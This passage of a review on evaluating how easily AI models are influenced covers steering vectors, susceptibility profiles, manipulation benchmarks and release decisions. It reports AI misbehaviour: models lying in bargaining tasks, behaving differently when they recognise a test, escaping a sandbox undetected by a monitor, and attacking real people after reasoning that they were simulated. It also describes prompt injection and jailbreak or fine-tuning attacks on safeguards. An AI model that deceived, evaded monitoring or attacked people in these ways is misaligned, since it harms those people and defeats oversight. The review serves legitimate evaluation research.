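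The same weights raised accuracy on the hardest questions by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. That is some evidence that an estimate from one model can be reused within its family.

This result is much weaker evidence that the method predicts the size of a response. The researchers took the target from the same test they used to measure the improvement, and they tried several targets and strengths before choosing one. The changes in weight were also large. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the better and worse replies. They say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. The target also called for a lower loss on questions where style was the same, but accuracy on those questions fell slightly.

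The method also requires a lot of computation. The estimates took about 2,000 hours on advanced chips, before any retraining. An evaluator concerned with only one fine-tuning attack might do better to run that attack directly.

### Activation steering

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a steering vector, researchers record the activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, then subtract one average from the other. While the model runs, they add a multiple of this difference $d$ to its activations $a$:

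$$a' = a + m\,d.$$

Here $m$ is the dose. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0). A dose of 0.5 would then turn activations of (2, 4) into (3, 4). The prompt and the weights stay the same. Dong and colleagues used this kind of steering to move a model's criterion for acting.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

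| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. The results in the table fit this conclusion, but Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and another layer might have worked better for the characters.

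The trait scores also don't show how much steering degrades the replies. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, whereas prompted replies scored about 80 and 88. As the dose rose, the trait usually became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. A low trait score at a high dose may therefore reflect incoherent replies rather than resistance to steering.

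### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Steering can have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of questions to look for warning signs in the activations from which the vectors are built. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. Braun argues that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. If a behaviour corresponds to different directions in different contexts, the average of those directions may not fit any of the contexts.

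Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this in September 2026 to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{V^+ + V^-},$$

where $\lVert d\rVert$ is the distance between the two average activations and $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the total variances within the two groups. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer, on the log-odds scale, as the dose rises. The correlation between the two was 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

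This seems to contradict Bas and Novak, who found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). But their measure of separation didn't allow for noise. Suppose that for each of two behaviours, the group averages are 2 units apart, but the variance within each group is 1 for the first behaviour and 16 for the second. The separation is the same, but the signal-to-noise ratios are 2 and 0.125. They also used the final trait score as their outcome instead of the change from baseline, and graded free text instead of multiple-choice answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

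Part of the newer correlation could come from differences in steering strength. A larger gap between the averages raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless researchers rescale the steering vectors to equal length, also makes each unit of $m$ a stronger push. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured how well the paired differences agreed in direction, which doesn't depend on length. That measure correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82 within each model.

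Other work from 2026 also links a model's internals to how easily it can be steered. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Billa in which layers that were more sensitive to small disturbances were harder to steer, with a correlation of −0.71 over 26 layers from five model families. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a model's internal states to predict whether steering will succeed before the model finishes its reply. However, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that the separation in Gemma 2 9B carried over to new outputs for a preference for immediate rewards but not for a survival instinct.

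### Large prompts and long training

Measurements that predict the effect of steering may not predict the effect of a prompt or of fine-tuning. The nearest test for prompts comes from Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula for the effect of examples in a prompt also covers steering. A steering dose $m$ adds $am$ to the log-odds, so it acts like a change in the baseline $b$ and alters how many examples the model needs. But the researchers fitted the formula to the model's answers at many doses, so it doesn't predict large prompt effects from internals alone. Two models with the same $a$ and $b$ could respond identically to steering and still differ in $\gamma$, their response to examples.

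The corrected reward model is the best evidence for fine-tuning, and it supports predicting the direction of a behaviour change rather than its size. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that steering vectors from early in pre-training still work after post-training. Such vectors can therefore remain effective through a lot of training, but this doesn't tell us how much the model's behaviour would change with more training.

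Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that Baker and colleagues' susceptibility describes a distribution of weights near the current ones, not what the network does when training continues. Truong measured the effect of continued training in a tiny network learning arithmetic, by saving copies during training and briefly changing a training setting in each. The responses 500 steps later were highly repeatable. Fifteen internal measurements helped predict how the response varied among copies from one training run. They failed to identify copies from different runs that would respond alike, since 30% of placebo analyses did at least as well. These measurements weren't susceptibilities or steering vectors, but the failure matters because an evaluator usually wants to compare separately trained models.

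No published study seems to have made the comparison that would settle whether a model's internals can predict its susceptibility. Researchers would estimate susceptibility from the internals of many models before applying any influence. They would then measure the same behaviour with 1 to 128 examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning runs of increasing length, and check whether the estimates predicted how much each model changed. The estimates should also predict this better than a simple baseline, the model's response to a small dose of influence, such as four examples or 16 training steps. Small doses take little compute to test but can miss a sharp change that appears only at larger doses, so internal measurements would add the most by predicting such changes.

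## Combining the results into a profile and checking it

An evaluator who has tested a model through several channels can combine the results into a susceptibility profile. Each row covers one influence and gives its channel and dose, the baseline, the change from baseline with its uncertainty, the ability the model retained, and the worst case the evaluator found.

Suppose two models, J and K, both score 80% on a test of general ability. The evaluator runs 1,000 trials with each influence and 1,000 without it.

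| Channel, dose and behaviour | Model | Baseline | Change (points) | Ability retained | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: three objections without evidence make it abandon a correct answer | J | 4% | +3 ± 2 | Accepts 85% of valid corrections | 11% with the worst of ten wordings |
| | K | 4% | +30 ± 3 | Accepts 86% of valid corrections | 52% with the worst of ten wordings |
| Tool content: one instruction planted in a web page makes it act for a stranger | J | 0% | +29 ± 3 | Completes 74% of users' tasks | 90% of scenarios breached within 100 attempts |
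| | K | 0% | +2 ± 1 | Completes 78% of users' tasks | 9% of scenarios breached within 100 attempts |
| Training: 500 steps on harmful examples make it comply with harmful requests | J | 2% | +78 ± 3 | 77% on the ability test | 95% with the worst of 40 settings |
| | K | 2% | +78 ± 3 | 76% on the ability test | 94% with the worst of 40 settings |

The ± figures are 95% intervals, calculated as if the trials were independent. They would be wider if the trials came from a few scenarios. The table includes an ability column because a model that ignored everything it read would show no change but would be useless. A full profile would also have rows for system prompts and surroundings.

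J suits a closed chat service, where users type every message, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and the model can't open web pages that might contain planted instructions. In the same service, K would abandon about a third of its correct answers when users kept objecting.

K becomes the better choice for an agent that reads untrusted web pages. If the agent visits a million pages and one in a thousand contains a planted instruction, J will follow about 290 of the 1,000 instructions and K about 20. K's weakness under objections matters less here because the agent's user mostly gives it a task and leaves. If the company published the weights, neither model's refusals would offer much protection.

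A single total would hide all of this, because the average change is 36.7 points for both models. An evaluator could weight the channels, but the right weights for a chat service would rank J first, while those for a web agent would rank K first. A total also treats a lost history answer and a stolen password equally, since each is one failure in its row.

### The Model Temperament Index

*MTI* proposes a Model Temperament Index with four axes, each with its own set of tests.

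| Axis | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much answers vary when neutral details change | The same question set in a hospital or a boardroom |
| Compliance | Whether the model gives way to instructions or pressure | Five increasingly forceful objections to its opinion |
| Sociality | Attention to people's feelings that nobody asked for | A scheduling request that mentions an exhausted team |
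| Resilience | How well performance holds up under stress | A question built on a false premise |

The evaluator first checks that a model can do something, such as write exactly three sentences, and then measures whether it does so when the instruction conflicts with its usual behaviour. This is meant to keep the evaluator from mistaking inability for resistance.

The study tested ten small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. Each model had about 193 runs at a temperature of zero with its default system prompt. On the opinion test, Gemma 2 9B gave up its opinion in every scenario, while Qwen3 8B, EXAONE 3.5 and Phi-4 mini never did.

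The data in *MTI* are too limited to show whether its four axes are independent or fairly strongly related. The paper concludes that they are largely independent because no correlation among the nine post-trained models was larger than 0.42 in either direction. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The largest one, −0.41 between Reactivity and Resilience, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.84 to +0.35.

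Each model's score is uncertain too. The published figures imply that the opinion test had ten scenarios, and a model that gives way in five of ten could have a true rate from 19% to 81%. Most of the scoring relies on keyword counts, and phrases such as "note that" count as signs of sociability. One Reactivity measure has the models rate how similar their own answers were.

The two-stage design also seems to have failed to filter out one case of inability. Llama 3.1 without post-training never changed its opinion and scored a perfect 1.0 for resisting false premises. But it also met only half of the formatting constraints and did very badly on complicated tasks, so it may never have engaged with the objections. The false-premise score is performance under stress divided by performance without it, so a model that performs equally badly in both conditions gets a perfect score.

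The index also condenses each profile into a four-letter code, using cut-offs chosen with data from these same ten models. Moving a cut-off by 0.05 would reclassify two or three of them. Mistral 7B and the much smaller SmolLM2 have the same code, but the code doesn't measure how much harm either would do in a particular job.

### A battery of 28 propensities

Romero and colleagues' battery is much broader, covering 28 tendencies in five groups: survival (such as risk aversion), needs, personality, influence over others, and values. For each tendency, experts wrote a rubric with seven levels from −3 to +3. GPT-4o then generated a total of 8,376 multiple-choice questions from the rubrics. An evaluator would place a model on a scale by applying graded system prompts and fitting the two-sided propensity model.

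Every question offers an option that serves the stated goal, an option that expresses the bias, and an option that is wrong for some other reason. Each question is designed to separate two neighbouring levels, so a model at +2 might fail a question that a model at +1 passes. As a result, each question tests for too much or too little of a tendency, but not both.

Romero and colleagues have not yet measured any AI system with the battery. They checked only how well GPT-5.1 agreed with the intended limits. It came within one level on both limits 83.2% of the time, but an annotator who always answered "−2 to +2" would do so 67% of the time, because the questions use six ranges in equal numbers and that answer is within one level on four of them. Exact agreement is harder to get by repeating one answer, and it varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

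Some of the scales may also overlap. The battery has separate scales for the need for power and for valuing power because psychologists distinguish the two in people. Romero and colleagues say it remains to be shown whether the distinction holds for AI. If it doesn't, a profile with 28 rows would measure fewer than 28 distinct tendencies. Many tendencies also have 420 questions, while conformity has only 48.

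### Framing, incentive and difficulty across tasks

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) applied the same three influences (framing, incentive and difficulty) to several tasks. They measured manipulation, defined as influencing someone by distorting, withholding or arranging information in ways that undermine an informed decision. Framing had five levels, from a system prompt that forbade manipulation to one that allowed it. Incentive had three levels of reward or penalty, and difficulty had three levels, set by how much manipulation would help the model succeed.

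Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, faced all 45 combinations in each of six tasks, for a total of 13,590 scenarios. In the bargaining task, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent can get more tokens by overstating. In the sales task, an agent answers a buyer's factual questions about a product that may be defective.

The researchers fitted a slope for each influence, which shows how much manipulation changed from one level to the next. These are the average sizes across the six models, ignoring direction, for the first five tasks:

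| Task | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Debate | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Shared fund | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Sales | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Committee | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each task has its own measure of manipulation. Difficulty had the largest effect in tasks where a model could gain by misrepresenting facts (debate, sales and committee), while framing or incentive did in tasks where it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do. An evaluator who varied only the framing would have found large effects in some tasks and almost none in others.

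The distinction between the two kinds of task is still tentative. Even with all six tasks, the difference between the groups isn't significant once the analysis allows for models sharing tasks ($p = 0.106$). In the debate task, difficulty is how strongly the jurors already disagree with the model, and the measure is how far their beliefs move. The slope relating the two may reflect the jurors' stubbornness more than the model's behaviour.

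A slope can also hide which change in the prompt had the most effect. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining results, Llama 3.3 70B lied in 1% of cases with a minimal prompt and 39% when the prompt permitted manipulation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 47% to 53%. Gemini still had the larger framing slope (0.12 against 0.08), mainly because forbidding manipulation cut its rate from 47% to zero. Llama's change is therefore the greater concern if a system prompt might be malicious, although Gemini's is more encouraging for anyone hoping to prevent lying with an instruction.

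### Four checks on a profile

**Repeatability.** A second measurement should give nearly the same result. *MTI* ran its models at a temperature of zero, so rerunning the same prompts would mostly reproduce the same answers. A better check uses fresh scenarios, or splits the existing ones into two halves and correlates the models' scores on each. This correlation, the reliability, also limits how closely two different measures can appear to be related. If their true correlation is $\rho$ and their reliabilities are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the expected correlation between the scores is roughly

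$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5, an evaluator would see only 0.4. Noisy tests therefore make traits look independent.

**Agreement between tests of the same trait.** If two tests both measure "compliance", they should rank models similarly. In *MTI*, the correlation between following formatting constraints and giving way on opinions was 0.002. The index treats these as separate facets of one axis, but a correlation so close to zero gives little reason to combine them. *MTI* acknowledges that the correlation may be low because the formatting scores were bunched between 0.68 and 0.95, which left little variation to correlate.

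**Prediction of new cases.** Zaman and colleagues did this well by registering predictions for a sixth task after studying five. In the sixth task, an agent sorts emails under a system prompt that discourages it from passing on certain complaints. As they predicted, framing mattered more than difficulty for all six models, but this didn't confirm which model would change most. To test a profile of a particular model, an evaluator should predict how much that model will change on new cases, then check whether the prediction is more accurate than assuming every model changes by the average amount. *MTI* compares its profiles with four models' behaviour in games such as poker, but only after the fact and without numerical predictions.

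**Stability across versions and surrounding software.** Llama 3.1 never gave up its opinion before post-training, but did so in half the scenarios afterward. Gemma 2 9B gave up its opinion every time and Gemma 3 4B half the time, although the two models also differ in size. A new version can therefore have a different profile from the model it replaces. *MTI* used only one system prompt per model, so it doesn't show what happens when a business adds its own instructions, tools or filters. A profile should name the model version, instructions, tools and filters, and the evaluator should rerun the relevant rows when any of them changes.

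### Does susceptibility carry over?

A model that resists one influence may not resist others, so testing for just one may not be enough. In *MTI*, Gemma 2 gave up every opinion under pressure but mostly rejected false premises, while Qwen3 never gave up an opinion but was the most vulnerable to false premises. Across the nine post-trained models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.07 between giving way on opinions and resisting false premises. With so few models and scenarios, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. Both influences also arrive in a user's messages, so these results don't compare channels.

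Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how often they manipulated when the prompt permitted it. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales. The researchers conclude that models have no general tendency to manipulate, but six models are too few to rule out a weak tendency. The comparison also uses rates from a single condition, so it measures propensity rather than susceptibility.

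Their slopes suggest a different answer for susceptibility. Rankings of the models by how strongly they responded to framing correlate at 0.67 to 0.81 among the bargaining, shared-fund and committee tasks. Gemini and Grok 4 were among the three most responsive models in each, and Claude was always in the bottom half. The agreement disappears in the sales task, where framing had little effect. With six models, even 0.81 falls just short of significance, and nobody specified this comparison in advance, so the pattern needs testing in a larger study before it counts as a finding. It also covers only one channel, the system prompt. Until someone measures the same models through several channels, a good result in one row can't replace a test of another.

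### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently because it suspects that someone is testing it. Let $p$ be its rate of some bad behaviour in ordinary use, $q$ the chance that it recognises the test, and $t$ its rate when it does. The evaluator then measures

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,t.$$

Suppose an influence raises a model's rate of misbehaviour from 5% to 30% when it doesn't recognise a test, but the model misbehaves only 2% of the time when it does. If it recognises half the tests in both conditions, the measured increase is 12.5 percentage points instead of 25. The distortion is worse if the influence itself reveals the test, as an implausible memo about the agent's replacement might. If the model recognises the test in 10% of baseline runs and 90% of runs with the memo, the measured rates are 4.7% and 4.8%, so a highly susceptible model appears almost unaffected by the memo.

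Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaved the same way in both conditions whenever it suspected a test, a true change of 25 points would be measured as one point. But a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure alone doesn't show how inaccurate the results are.

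The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes a model's awareness of being tested from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

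To check whether a result arose because the model recognized a test, the evaluator can vary the clues at random, for instance by giving half the runs a realistic inbox and half an obviously artificial one. If the angry customer or planted memo has the same effect in both halves, recognition is less likely to explain the result. The evaluator can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is weaker evidence because the two sets may differ in other ways and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

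Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and excuse bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

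Better behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this case, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved the newer models or they recognised the test.

### From a profile to a release decision

Suppose a company wants to release K as a web agent. The company first identifies which channels outsiders can reach. Strangers can write web pages, only the account holder can talk to the agent, and nobody outside the company can train it. Before looking at the results, the company decides to accept planted instructions succeeding within 100 attempts in at most 5% of scenarios.

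K fails because attackers breached 9% of scenarios. The attackers' average success rate of 2% per attempt would have passed, so the company must specify which number the limit applies to. The company adds a step requiring the user to approve every payment and message, then reruns the test. Attackers now breach 6 of 200 scenarios, or 3%, and K still completes 75% of its tasks. But with 200 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, so the company needs more scenarios to be confident that K meets the limit.

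If K passes, the decision covers only K with the approval step. A product team that later removes that step to make the agent faster will be running a system that failed.

### "It cannot" and "it cannot readily be made to"

A developer might call a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because it tends not to use the ability, because people would find it hard to make the model use it, or because other safeguards would stop the harm. Each claim needs different evidence. Grey and Segerie point out that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Evaluators who claim that a model lacks an ability therefore have to try hard to bring it out, with good tools, many attempts and fine-tuning. If they claim instead that the model can't easily be made to use the ability, they have to state who is trying, by what route and with how much effort.

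One of AISI's tests for its December 2026 report shows how much these claims can differ. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The refusals are evidence about how readily someone could make the model escape, but they don't show that it is unable to, and its successful attempts prove that it sometimes can.

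Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately for several of these claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

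Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the strength of the company's argument than about the models.

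How long a low rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough, a more capable successor needs a new argument, even if it is no easier to influence. In another area, the automation of AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

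A rating based on resistance can become outdated when someone finds a better attack. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, measures resistance by how long AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. This is a large improvement, but every system they tested remained vulnerable, and several hours is not much for a determined attacker.

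The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of systemic risk. It puts vulnerability to the removal of safeguards under another heading, along with affordances such as access to tools. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. These provisions cover part of what a susceptibility profile measures, mainly the rows on deliberate attacks. An AI tutor that abandons correct answers whenever a pupil objects would be harder to place under the code.

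Under such a scheme, J's baseline rate of complying with 2% of harmful requests is useful evidence about a closed service, where the company controls the weights and can watch for misuse. It is almost no evidence about an open-weight release, because 500 steps of training raise the rate to 80% and leave J with nearly all its ability. For that release, the developer would have to show that J lacks the knowledge or skill to give dangerous help even with its refusals removed.
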